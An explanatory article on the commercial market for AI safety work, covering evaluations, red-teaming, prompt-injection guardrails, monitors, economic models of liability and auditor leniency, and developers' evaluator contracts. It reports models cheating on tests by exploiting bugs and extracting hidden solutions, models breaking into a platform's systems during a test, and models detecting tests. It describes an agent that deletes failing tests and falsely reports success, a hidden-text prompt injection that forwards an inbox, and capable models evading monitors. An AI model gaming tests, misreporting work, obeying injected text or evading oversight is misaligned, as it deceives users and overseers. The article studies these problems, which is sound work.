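# AI safety work that has paying customers: evaluations, red-teaming, security and interpretability tools

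## What is sold, who pays, and how to judge it

AI safety is research and engineering meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Donors support much of the work done outside the AI companies, but some of it has customers. AI developers, the companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, hire outsiders to test their models. Government agencies also pay for tests, and ordinary businesses buy software to protect the AI systems they run. This trade raises two questions: how much of the work would sell without donors or legal pressure, and whether the purchases lower catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm on the scale of mass casualties or lasting loss of human control over AI systems. Sales don't measure the reduction in risk, because a product can sell well without affecting catastrophic risk and a test designed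 for that risk may have no paying customer.

### Four products

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or whether its safeguards work. The customer receives a report, usually with a score and an account of how the testers arrived at it. In June 2026 the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model awaiting deployment. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, and access to the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR uses the results to work out the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time. The model exploited bugs in the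 test environment and extracted hidden solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. The evaluation mainly gave OpenAI a finding about cheating, and OpenAI paid nothing for it because METR accepts no payment for such work.

Evaluation also includes work that has little to do with danger. Vals AI, a for-profit company, builds benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that measure how well models do the work of particular industries. In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, authorised the data company Scale AI to evaluate models on its behalf. The planned tests covered mathematics, reasoning and coding, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Curi (2026), in *Inside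 the scramble for trusted AI cops*, traces some existing evaluation systems to efforts to market new models. Evaluation revenue by itself is therefore weak evidence that anyone is buying safety.

Red-teaming means attacking or provoking an AI system to find its failures before others do. The customer receives a list of failures, ideally with the steps to reproduce each one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company hired outside cybersecurity experts to test whether GPT-4 could help a hacker. They found that it could explain some software vulnerabilities if the source code fit into the model's input, but that it did poorly at building working attacks on them. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse malicious requests of this kind.

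Security products run alongside an AI system for as long as it is in use. A guardrail is software that screens a model's inputs, outputs or actions and blocks some of them. One of the main things it is meant to stop is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model reads to make it act against its user or operator. For example, an email might contain a line in white type that tells an AI assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The customer pays a subscription, routes its traffic through the guardrail and receives decisions to allow or block it. Monitoring software is similar. Eric, a co-founder of the recruiting company RippleMatch, described one such product in an early list of ideas for safety businesses. It would take in every response a model gives, show selected failures on a dashboard and alert a person in real time. He expected companies to watch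 mostly for mundane problems.

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to learn why it behaves as it does. Interpretability tools are software for examining activations, the numbers a model computes between its input and its output, and relating them to behaviour. Eric's list also includes a plausible customer for these tools, a company that automates recruiters' phone interviews and has to explain whether bias affected a decision. He imagined an open-source package that is free to download, with paid security, support and services.

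### How outside testing grew

In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting external experts to probe GPT-4, which it released the following March. It also gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Beth Barnes, who had just left OpenAI, was starting an evaluations team. ARC tested whether the model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. It found the model ineffective at these tasks, but it never had the final version and could not train the model further for them. The team became METR in December 2023. By then 15 companies had made voluntary commitments on testing to the Biden administration and 29 countries had signed a declaration supporting it, while METR's own policy director told TIME that "the evals are not ready". OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House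 pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By that point the institute's successor had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to its parent agency, NIST. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, during a safety test. In August the White House went over a framework for vetting new models with the companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. In September Anthropic announced that it would take in staff of the consulting firm Accenture as embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access much like an employee's. The same month, President Trump presented a voluntary accord that encouraged developers to engage an independent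 auditor or evaluator.

### The buyers and what they want

Developers want evidence that a model is safe to release. For some years they could cite low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, on the argument that a model that cannot do dangerous things must be safe. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described in January 2025 how that argument was ceasing to hold as models mastered the tests, so developers needed evidence that their countermeasures would work. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, distinguishes confirmation, in which an outsider checks how the developer ran its own assessment and whether the conclusions follow, from robustness work, in which the outsider tests the same claims by other methods. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and Eric judged that the market for selling to them was small, with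 large sums possible from each customer.

Governments want to know how a model could help a hostile state or a terrorist before its public release. They also use AI themselves. In 2024 the US Department of Defense gave Scale AI a one-year contract to develop a way to test the department's language models.

Businesses that deploy AI have more immediate worries, such as leaked customer records, biased decisions, assistants that strangers can hijack, and failed audits. Many firms evaluate AI systems for clients, including the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen. Eric expected every company that deploys frontier models to need some kind of audit. He also thought that checking compliance would make a better business than testing for dangerous capabilities, which he expected to stay manual for a long time and so not scale. If he was right, suppliers have a commercial reason to move away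 from the work that matters most for catastrophic risk.

An insurer that covers losses from AI needs to know how likely a claim is, and a test result can help it set a premium or refuse a policy. Insurance and inspection were combined long before AI. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association that both inspected and insured boilers. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces the German inspection bodies known as TÜV to that association and proposes them as a model for AI.

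### Kinds of money

Discussions of this market often add together different kinds of revenue. The plainest kind comes from repeat sales, where a customer uses the product and pays again although it could have stopped. Another kind comes from mandated demand, meaning purchases that a law, a public pledge or a contract requires. On 3 December 2026, for example, the White House said that six companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, a deadline reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors will be paid, but those payments won't show whether any of the six companies would have bought an audit without the pledge.

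A government agency may sign a contract to meet its own need, as with the Department of Defense, or because of a political decision to pay for something on the public's behalf. Either way, a one-year contract becomes a repeat sale only when the agency renews it.

Some of suppliers' funding comes from investors and donors rather than customers. In August 2026, Vals AI announced a $40 million funding round and METR announced about $71 million in donors' commitments, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Free model access is the easiest form of support to overlook because no money is paid. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and tokens, the units developers use to meter model use. METR has also disclosed that such benefits give it an incentive to stay on good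 terms with the companies.

A company's valuation is calculated from what investors pay for a share of it, so it doesn't measure sales. If a fund pays $50 million for a tenth of a company, the company is valued at $500 million, though it can have no revenue at all. The fund is betting on future sales or on a larger firm buying the company, and the bet may be a good one. The same caution applies to the valuation of Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools. Venture funding can also inflate the sales a company does make, since it allows the company to charge less than the work costs for years.

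A large grant shows that a donor thinks the work is important, and donors sometimes fund work because no customer will. Grants can also reduce sales. Eric warned that any evaluation business would have to compete with nonprofits that offer the same service for free.

### The market test and the risk test

Work passes the market test if customers who are free not to buy it pay for it repeatedly, at a price that covers its cost without donations. Mandated purchases fail because the customer has no choice, and a pilot project doesn't pass until the customer buys again. Covering the cost is harder than it looks. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that to make a harder version of one popular cybersecurity benchmark, his team would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.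 If an evaluator relies on free tokens, its prices don't reflect the full cost of its work.

The risk test puts three questions to a purchase:

- Does it address a possible catastrophe?
- Would the work have gone undone without it?
- Can its result change a decision?

A "no" to any of them means that the purchase does little about catastrophic risk, however good the product.

A hypothetical bank has an AI assistant that reads customers' emails and can start payments, so it subscribes to a filter against prompt injection. The purchase passes the market test if the bank renews for a second and a third year, no regulator has demanded the filter, and the vendor covers its costs from fees. It fails if investors are covering the vendor's losses or the bank only wants something to show an examiner.

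The filter does worse on the risk test. A hidden instruction could empty accounts or expose records, which is serious for the bank and its customers but far from mass casualties. The work would also have been done anyway, because the bank stands to lose its own money and would have bought a rival's filter or built one. The filter does change decisions, since it blocks messages many times a day. Similar filters could protect AI agents in a power grid, where a hijacking might be catastrophic, but that is a reason to look at what grid operators buy. The bank's fee helps those operators only indirectly, by paying for the vendor's research.

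Suppose a developer pays an outside firm to test for covert misbehaviour, such as whether a new model sabotages code when nobody appears to be watching. The firm has few possible customers, and nonprofits do related work for free. The purchase would pass the market test if the developer hired the firm again for each new model without having pledged to, and paid enough to cover the testers' salaries and computing. A single engagement shortly after a public promise would be very weak evidence of lasting demand.

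Testing whether a model hides its misbehaviour bears on catastrophic risk, because such a model is one route to losing control of AI systems. The developer's own staff might have done the work anyway. If they already run the same test, an outsider adds a check on their reasoning, and an outsider with new methods adds more. It is harder to judge whether the result can change a decision, since it has to arrive while the developer can still delay the model, retrain it or restrict its use. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, thinks even a test before release comes late, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training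 or internal testing.

A developer in a hurry would most like to buy a clean result, but a clean result is also weaker evidence than it seems. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour may show only that the model detected the test. A developer learns something definite when it catches its model in sabotage, and much less when it catches nothing.

### Compliance theatre

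Compliance theatre means checks that satisfy a requirement on paper without changing the risk. It need not involve dishonesty, since a competent evaluator can do careful work that could never have affected anything.

The best evidence that a test was only for show would come from the buyer's decisions. For example, a developer might keep to a release date it fixed before the test, whatever the testers found, or treat models that failed exactly like models that passed. Outsiders rarely see records of these decisions, so they have to judge by the conditions the testers worked under. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model but received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The short time is suggestive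 but doesn't prove that the test was for show, because SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit and disclosed the shortfall, and a narrow test can still catch a glaring danger.

Control over publication is another warning sign, though its significance also depends on the case. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR still reported that the model cheated more than any other public model it had evaluated, a finding OpenAI was unlikely to want to advertise.

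Unwelcome findings are evidence that outside evaluations are not just for show. In the original version of its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support the company's case that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. On another occasion, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In both cases METR was free enough to report bad news, but whether its work reduced the risk depends on what Anthropic fixed or reconsidered afterwards.

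## What economic theory predicts about selling safety

Economists have explained why firms spend too little on preventing accidents that hurt strangers, why buyers who can't judge quality end up with poor goods, and why auditors are lenient with the clients who pay them. Their models concern nuclear plants, used cars and mortgage bonds, but the conditions that cause these problems also exist in much of AI safety. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be strangers to the developer, few people can judge the quality of an evaluation, and the developer often chooses and pays the evaluator.

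### Harm the buyer never pays for

A company has a selfish reason to prevent an accident if the accident would cost it money. Harm to strangers costs it nothing unless a court orders compensation or customers leave, and economists call the part it doesn't pay for external. Liability law makes the company pay for some of this harm, but only up to the amount it can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage. That person loses $30,000, the same as if the damage had been $30,000, and so has no financial reason to treat the larger accident as worse. Shavell also describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

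In Shavell's model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, x, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident would do harm L, society is best off when x + p(x) × L is as small as possible. A risk-neutral company with assets A that are smaller than L minimises x + p(x) × A instead. It stops adding precautions once another dollar of care would save it less than a dollar, even if that dollar would prevent a hundred dollars of harm to other people.

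The same reasoning gives the most that a buyer should pay for a safety product. If the product lowers the chance of harm by Δp, then:

- value to the buyer = Δp × min(L, A), where min means the smaller of the two
- value to society = Δp × L

Suppose a programme of evaluations lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one in a thousand. The catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm, and the developer has $100 billion to lose. By contrast, suppose a routine data leak would cost $50 million and a filter lowers its chance by one in ten.

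| | Catastrophe | Data leak |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in probability (Δp) | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Harm (L) | $10 trillion | $50 million |
| Assets the buyer can lose (A) | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Value to the buyer | $100 million | $5 million |
| Value to society | $10 billion | $5 million |

If the evaluation programme cost $1 billion, it would bring society benefits worth ten times that but leave the developer $900 million worse off. Preventing the data leak is worth nearly as much to the company as to society. The small difference arises because some people whose records leak never sue and so bear the loss themselves. Self-interest is therefore enough reason for a company to buy the filter.

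Under the formula, developers would still have reason to spend money on preventing catastrophe, since $100 million would pay for a lot of testing. A $1 million test is worth buying if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by just one in 100,000. The gap matters more for expensive measures, such as holding back a finished model for months. A developer that follows its financial interest may therefore pay readily for tests but hesitate to act on the results, which is the issue in the last question of the risk test.

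A is more than the company's cash, because shareholders can lose the whole value of the company, including profits it hasn't yet made. The formula also leaves out that managers may care about the victims or expect to be among them, which would raise the value of safety to the buyer. Other omissions lower it, since victims would have to prove which model caused the harm, and a large enough disaster might leave no court to hear their claims.

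Demand for safety also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability a company pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took less than due care. Suppose a precaution costs $150 million and cuts the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe from 0.002 to 0.001. Under strict liability the developer expects to lose $200 million without the precaution and $250 million with it, including the cost of the precaution, so it doesn't buy. Under negligence the precaution ends its liability, so the developer compares a cost of $150 million with an expected loss of $200 million, and buys. Shavell shows that a negligence rule can in this way produce the right level of care even from companies that couldn't pay for the harm. But a developer that buys safety to avoid liability will look for the cheapest measure that a judge accepts as due care. If judges can't tell a thorough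 evaluation from a shallow one, the rule creates demand for shallow ones.

Limited assets also reduce the demand for insurance. In the example of the person with $30,000, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the buyer would otherwise escape. For the developer the share would be 99 per cent, so it has little reason to buy full cover voluntarily. Governments can make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that this improves care if insurers can observe how careful clients are and charge careless ones more, but weakens clients' reason to be careful if insurers can't. Evaluators could sell insurers information about how careful a client is. But insurers' assets are limited too, and none could pay out $10 trillion, so premiums would reflect only the part of the harm that the insurer could cover.

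### Buyers who can't judge quality

So far we have assumed that the buyer knows Δp, but a real buyer of an evaluation has to guess it. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how badly a market can work when only the seller knows the quality of the goods. Suppose used cars range in quality from 0 to 2, with every level equally common. An owner values a car at its quality in thousands of dollars, and a buyer values it at one and a half times as much, so every car should be sold. At a price of $1,000, however, only the owners of cars worth less than $1,000 to them will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers refuse to pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, owners of cars worth more than that withdraw them, and buyers will pay only about $560 for the rest. At any price, the cars on offer are worth less to buyers on average than the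 price, so no cars are sold.

The same could happen with evaluations. Suppose a thorough evaluation costs $1 million to carry out and is worth $1.5 million to the buyer, while a shallow one costs $50,000 and is worth $100,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart, and who believes that half of all evaluators are thorough, will pay up to $800,000. The thorough evaluators lose money at that price and leave. Once buyers realise that only shallow evaluators remain, they pay no more than $100,000. Only shallow evaluations are then sold, even though buyers would have paid enough for thorough ones if they could have identified them.

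A company that buys a test for hidden sabotage may never learn whether the test was any good, because a clean report looks the same whether the model was safe or the evaluator missed the problem. This makes the test a credence good, meaning a service whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, credit Michael Darby and Edi Karni with adding the category to economics in 1973. A car mechanic, who also sells a credence good, can cheat by doing too little, by doing unnecessary work, or by charging for work that never happened. Customers have good reason to worry about such cheating. In a Swiss study that Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite, the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

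In their model, either verifiability or liability can keep sellers honest when customers are alike and stay with the seller who diagnoses the problem. Verifiability means that the customer can check what the seller did, and liability means that the seller pays if the treatment was insufficient. Without either, every seller provides the cheap treatment, whatever the customer needs. Customers know this and keep buying only if the cheap treatment is worth its price on average. If h is the chance that a customer needs the expensive treatment and v is the value of a solved problem, trade continues as long as (1 − h) × v covers the cost of the diagnosis and the cheap treatment.

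A low h sustains this bad market. If only one model in a hundred has a danger that a shallow check would miss, the check gives the right answer 99 times out of 100. Customers would have little to complain about and could renew for years, so the business could succeed without ever catching the dangerous model. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's analysis, customers notice when a treatment fails, but a developer might not notice a hidden danger until it caused harm.

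Developers that buy AI evaluations can verify much of what they get, because their staff have the expertise to read the evaluator's transcripts, rerun its tests and judge its methods. A bank or hospital that buys a guardrail usually has less expertise, and might also pay for protection against threats it doesn't face. Liability helps less with catastrophic risk, because an evaluator with $50 million in assets is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the damages, when the harm runs to trillions.

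Even a developer with the expertise to judge an evaluation may buy a weak one if it mainly wants to reassure regulators, customers and the public, who can't check the work. If they give as much credit for a four-day test as for a four-week one, the developer has a reason to buy the shorter test.

Akerlof lists institutions that help in such markets, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A guarantee shifts the risk to the seller, so it works only if the seller can pay. A brand name lets customers retaliate when quality falls short of what they expected, but only if they find out. Licences and standards can work even if the seller can't pay and customers can't judge quality, but they usually certify things that an inspector can see, such as training or the length of a test. Dulleck and Kerschbamer add separating diagnosis from treatment, as when the law stops doctors from selling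 the drugs they prescribe. A security company that tests a client's chatbot for prompt injection and then offers its own filter has the conflict of interest that this separation removes.

### Evaluators who depend on the client

A developer that wants a reassuring report also has some power to get one, since it can hire someone else next time. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models this problem for agencies that rate bonds. In the model, an agency examines a bond and proposes a rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. Since no issuer pays for a bad rating, the agency earns its fee only by giving a good one. Inflating a rating puts the agency's reputation at risk, but investors find out that it lied only if the bond defaults. The agency therefore inflates its ratings whenever the fee is larger than what it expects to lose from the damage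 to its reputation.

AI evaluators typically hope for a series of contracts, so a simplified version of the condition fits them better. Leniency pays when

q × F > d × R

where q is the added chance of losing the client after a bad report, F is the value of the future fees from that client, d is the chance that someone exposes the leniency, and R is the loss that exposure would bring. Suppose a bad report raises the chance of losing the client by 0.3 and the future fees are worth $10 million. Honesty then costs the evaluator $3 million on average. If leniency has a 5 per cent chance of coming to light and would cost $40 million when it did, the expected penalty is only $2 million, so leniency pays. The evaluator would do better to be honest if the chance of exposure rose above 7.5 per cent, or if it had more than $60 million to lose.

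Because catastrophes are rare, d, the chance that a lenient report is exposed, is low. Most models with a serious hidden flaw won't cause a disaster in any given year, and without a disaster nobody may ever check the report. Suppose one lenient report in 200 leads to a catastrophe that investigators trace back to it, and nothing else would reveal the leniency. An evaluator that would lose $3 million by being honest then needs to have $600 million at stake before the threat of exposure deters it, and a small firm doesn't have that much to lose. The theory therefore predicts that evaluators will be more honest about faults that users would find within a week of release than about faults that might show up once in a decade.

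In *Believe Only What You See*, Mahmoud Elamin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds a more hopeful result for small values of d. He studies an agency that issues ratings repeatedly. The agency never reveals what it knows if nobody can ever verify a rating, but with any chance of verification, however small, an agency that cares enough about its future profits reveals everything. A long-established evaluator might be that patient, but a startup that needs its next contract to survive probably won't be. It may be easier to raise d, for example by having a second evaluator repeat some tests or by publishing enough detail for outsiders to find mistakes.

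Bolton and colleagues also conclude that agencies favour their most important clients. There are so few frontier AI developers that each one is important to an evaluator. They find, too, that ratings become less honest when more investors take them at face value, as tends to happen in a boom. The AI equivalent would be a public that accepts the label "independently tested" without further questions. Competition can make matters worse, because an issuer with two agencies to choose from can publish only the better rating. They cite Becker and Milbourn, who found that the quality of bond ratings fell as the agency Fitch became a stronger competitor. Researchers have since tested in the field how auditors' reports change when their pay changes.

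Their remedies are to make clients pay before they see the rating, to publish every rating a client requests, and to have someone oversee the methods. Oversight is needed because an agency that has already been paid has less reason to work carefully. Paying in advance would help AI evaluation less than bond ratings, since an evaluator that already has this year's fee can still worry about next year's contract. Nonprofits have the same problem, since for METR free access to models takes the place of F.

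### The case for selling safety anyway

Some people who want to reduce catastrophic risk are founding companies, although these theories, taken alone, imply that they should rely on donors and governments. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research explains why in *The case for AGI safety products*. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as systems that could competently run research projects that would take an expert six months or more, and an AGI safety product as one that makes such systems meaningfully safer and also earns a profit. Apollo has acted on this argument by becoming a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit) and building Watcher, a monitor for coding agents.

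Hobbhahn compares AI safety to solar power. For decades the obstacle to solar power was scientific, so the work belonged in universities and research institutes. Later the obstacle was manufacturing panels on a large scale and getting people to install them, which companies do better. He thinks parts of AI safety have reached this second stage, and that developers of safety tools now learn at least as much from customers' reactions as from traditional research. The theory of credence goods points to a weakness in the comparison, since buyers can measure how much electricity a solar panel produces but not how many catastrophes an evaluation prevented. The analogy therefore works best for products whose failures customers see often.

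Hobbhahn answers that work on visible failures will carry over to invisible ones. He expects the first systems that can automate AI research to be scaled-up versions of today's models, so tools for testing and monitoring today's agents should still be useful then. Ordinary customers and safety researchers also share some problems. File access controls protect a company against dishonest employees and would also restrict a misaligned AI agent. A well-calibrated monitor built to catch leaks could be adapted to catch other kinds of misbehaviour. Hobbhahn acknowledges that his argument depends on this transfer, and anyone who thinks safety requires a theoretical breakthrough should reject it. In the longer version of *The case for AGI safety products*, he names monitoring as the most obvious candidate for transfer but adds that this hasn't yet been confirmed in practice.

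Hobbhahn also argues that as AI takes over more of the economy, its users will need tools to control it, and he notes that IT security is worth 5 to 10 per cent of the IT market. Safety research increasingly depends on buying computing power for automated testing. He estimated that an organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on this in 2026 or 2027, and he expects investors to provide such sums faster than donors.

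BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses and a startup incubator, bases its case for selling safety mainly on access to capital. It estimates that venture investors put about $190 billion into AI in 2025. Flapping Airplanes, a young company, raised $180 million in a single round, about as much as some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give in a year. A startup can also offer shares to engineers, and its product reaches people who would never read a research paper.

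BlueDot treats the idea that safety has a large market as a hypothesis founders can test. Its stronger point is that "revenue is a reality check". A nonprofit can spend years on a tool nobody uses as long as it persuades grantmakers, while a company with a useless tool runs out of customers. This is an advantage, but revenue measures only what the product is worth to the buyer. A safety product can be very valuable and still fail to sell when the harm it prevents would fall on people other than the buyer or exceed the buyer's assets. BlueDot acknowledges this problem, calling markets terrible at pricing safety.

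Another of its arguments still holds despite this objection. Governments find it easier to require a safety measure that companies can already buy. Even a product with modest voluntary sales could therefore reduce risk by showing legislators that the measure works and what it costs. The product would need voluntary customers at first, but later sales would come from the legal requirement.

BlueDot also compares AI to card payments. A payment passes through a shop's terminal, a processor, a card network and a bank, and each can stop a fraud. A request to an AI application likewise passes through several companies' software, which gives startups many places to add a check. The comparison suits misuse of products already on sale, but it doesn't cover harm that a model causes inside the company developing it, before any customer's software is involved.

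### Mission drift, lost staff and faster AI

A safety company may stop doing safety work, which Hobbhahn calls getting "pulled sideways." For example, a startup might sell safety evaluations to developers, who also want capability tests and simulated tasks for training their models. These pay better, so the startup makes more of them. Another startup might find that developers are too small a market and turn to ordinary businesses, whose problems have little to do with catastrophic risk. Each startup has a plausible excuse for every step, for example that the extra revenue will pay for more safety work later. Hobbhahn worries that he could fall into such motivated reasoning himself.

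He replies that founders who care about the risk will resist the pull better than founders who only want to make money, and that if they stay out, others will build the products later and worse. An earlier guide from the research organisation Apart, *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, advises founders to resist it by taking investment late, writing company rules that keep them in control, and making sure that profit and safety are aligned before they grow. All of this can slow the drift but can't remove its cause, because it doesn't create customers for work that nobody wants to buy.

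BlueDot makes the bolder claim that mission drift is often "a feature rather than a bug", because it corrects a mission that was mistaken from the start. That is surely right sometimes. If customers ignore a clumsy monitoring tool and ask for a simpler one, the founder should listen. But BlueDot takes customers' indifference as a sign that the work has little value, and Shavell's model gives another explanation for it. Customers would also ignore a tool that prevented $10 trillion of harm to other people if it did little for them. Drift is healthy when a company finds a better way to reduce the same risk, but usually not when it switches to reducing whatever harms the buyer.

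A company also needs staff, and few people understand extreme risks from AI. If they leave nonprofits or government institutes to sell software, they stop doing work that no customer will pay for. In discussing trade secrets, BlueDot assumes that startups bring new people into the field rather than moving existing ones around. That is reasonable for much of a growing company's workforce, because high pay and shares could attract engineers who would never have joined a nonprofit. The assumption is weaker for founders, since Hobbhahn himself says that the people with the most expertise work either at nonprofits or at frontier developers. A company good enough to matter will therefore probably begin by taking some of them away from those jobs.

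The remaining objection is that safety products speed up AI. A reader of Hobbhahn's post who was considering building monitors asked whether monitors would just make AI more reliable for business use, and so more profitable. Hobbhahn replied that good monitors would plausibly make applications more capable but were unlikely to advance the most powerful models, because hundreds of people at the developers already work on that full-time. He judged the risk low and the benefit high. The reader then pointed out that more useful applications would still make it more profitable to develop the underlying models.

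Total risk depends on both how carefully a company acts and how much it acts, a distinction Shavell draws. If a monitor halves the chance that any one agent does serious harm, and companies respond by running three times as many agents, the total risk rises by half. Whether companies expand like this depends on how much fear of failures is holding them back. A monitor is much more likely to reduce risk where companies would have deployed the agents anyway. Hobbhahn's reply addresses the technical help that a monitor might give developers, but not the effect of larger sales.

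### When customers and the public want the same thing

An agent that deceives its user is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix some code, and it deletes the failing tests and reports that everything passes. The programmer loses time and perhaps data, will probably discover the deception, and can stop paying for the agent. A company with a thousand programmers has a selfish reason to buy a monitor that catches such behaviour, and it can compare rival monitors by how many incidents they find. The same monitor might one day catch an agent that is sabotaging safety research or trying to escape control.

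The interests coincide in this example because several conditions hold. The buyer suffers the harm and can afford to pay for it, so it values preventing the harm about as much as society does. The failure happens often enough for the buyer to tell a good product from a bad one. The methods that catch the everyday failure also work on the dangerous version. If any of these conditions is missing, sales are much weaker evidence about the risk.

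The last is the hardest to establish. Today's agents often deceive clumsily. A monitor that sells because it catches clumsy deception may miss a capable model that behaves well until the stakes are high. Customers wouldn't notice this, so they wouldn't pay to correct it. A vendor that wanted its product to reduce catastrophic risk would have to test it against rarer and better-hidden attacks than its customers ask about, and accept the cost.

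Users also don't object to every kind of deception, and some may want an agent that misleads a regulator or a competitor on their behalf. A model that helps a stranger make a biological weapon doesn't harm the developer's other customers until someone uses the weapon, and those customers may prefer a model that refuses fewer biology questions. Customer pressure won't produce tests for that danger, so demand for those tests has to come from concerned developers, insurers or governments.

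## What AI developers' contracts and disclosures show

Developers rarely reveal what they pay evaluators, but they do publish some of the terms. Contracts, announcements and system cards (documents released with a new model that describe its tests and safeguards) show who tested what, and under which restrictions. Developers write most of these documents themselves, so the documents are most convincing when they disclose something unflattering to the company, such as limits on what its testers may publish.

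### OpenAI's terms for outside assessors

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's use of outside testers in unusual detail. OpenAI has outsiders run their own evaluations on early versions of a model, review the methods of its internal tests, and try realistic tasks in fields they know, such as biology. For GPT-5, the outside tests covered hacking, planning laboratory work, acting unsupervised for long periods, and scheming (covertly pursuing aims the developer didn't intend). Several testers could read the model's raw chain of thought, and some had versions with fewer safeguards. Most of this work bears on catastrophic risk, so it does well on the first question of the risk test.

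OpenAI offers every outside assessor compensation through direct payment, credits for using its models, or both, though some decline it. OpenAI says payment never depends on the results. This rule removes the most direct reward for leniency, which is present in the bond-rating model of Bolton and colleagues, where the issuer pays only for a rating it likes. Assessors still have a reason to want the next contract, and OpenAI decides who gets it.

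OpenAI also published extracts from its contracts with evaluators. An evaluator may use its results for research, teaching and academic publication on three conditions. The use can't be commercial, it can't reveal OpenAI's confidential information without written permission, and OpenAI must approve the text in writing before anyone outside sees it. OpenAI says it checks these texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause doesn't limit its reasons for refusing approval.

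Confidential information includes the outputs of any model that the public can't yet use, and anything the evaluator made or discovered by using that model. Confidentiality depends on the model's status on the proposed publication date. An evaluator therefore needs permission to publish results from a model before its release, but faces fewer restrictions on results from that version afterward. Results from an early snapshot that OpenAI never releases stay confidential. This could matter a lot, because developers are most likely to retrain or discard the snapshots that behave worst.

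Another clause makes all of the supplier's work product and the terms of the agreement confidential, so a supplier is not allowed to disclose its own fee.

Another extract, apparently from a different agreement, is less restrictive. Most information, except trade secrets, stops being confidential after two years, and researchers may publish non-commercial findings about a publicly available version of the technology without asking permission. They may also disclose what a law or court requires if they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. None of the published exceptions covers a voluntary warning to a regulator about a dangerous model, but the parts of the contracts that OpenAI hasn't published may.

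An insurer might pay for a careful report on a developer's models, but the ban on commercial use stops the evaluator from selling its findings to anyone besides the developer. The developer's fee or a donor therefore has to cover the whole cost of the work.

OpenAI has approved reports from several suppliers, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo's on the earlier model o1. The approval clause's main effect may be that evaluators leave out material they expect OpenAI to object to, and nobody outside the negotiations can measure that.

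### Suppliers that charge and a nonprofit that doesn't

In a survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs among its outside testers. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, is a commercial firm that tests how well models can hack. Gray Swan, another security company, sells red-teaming of AI models.

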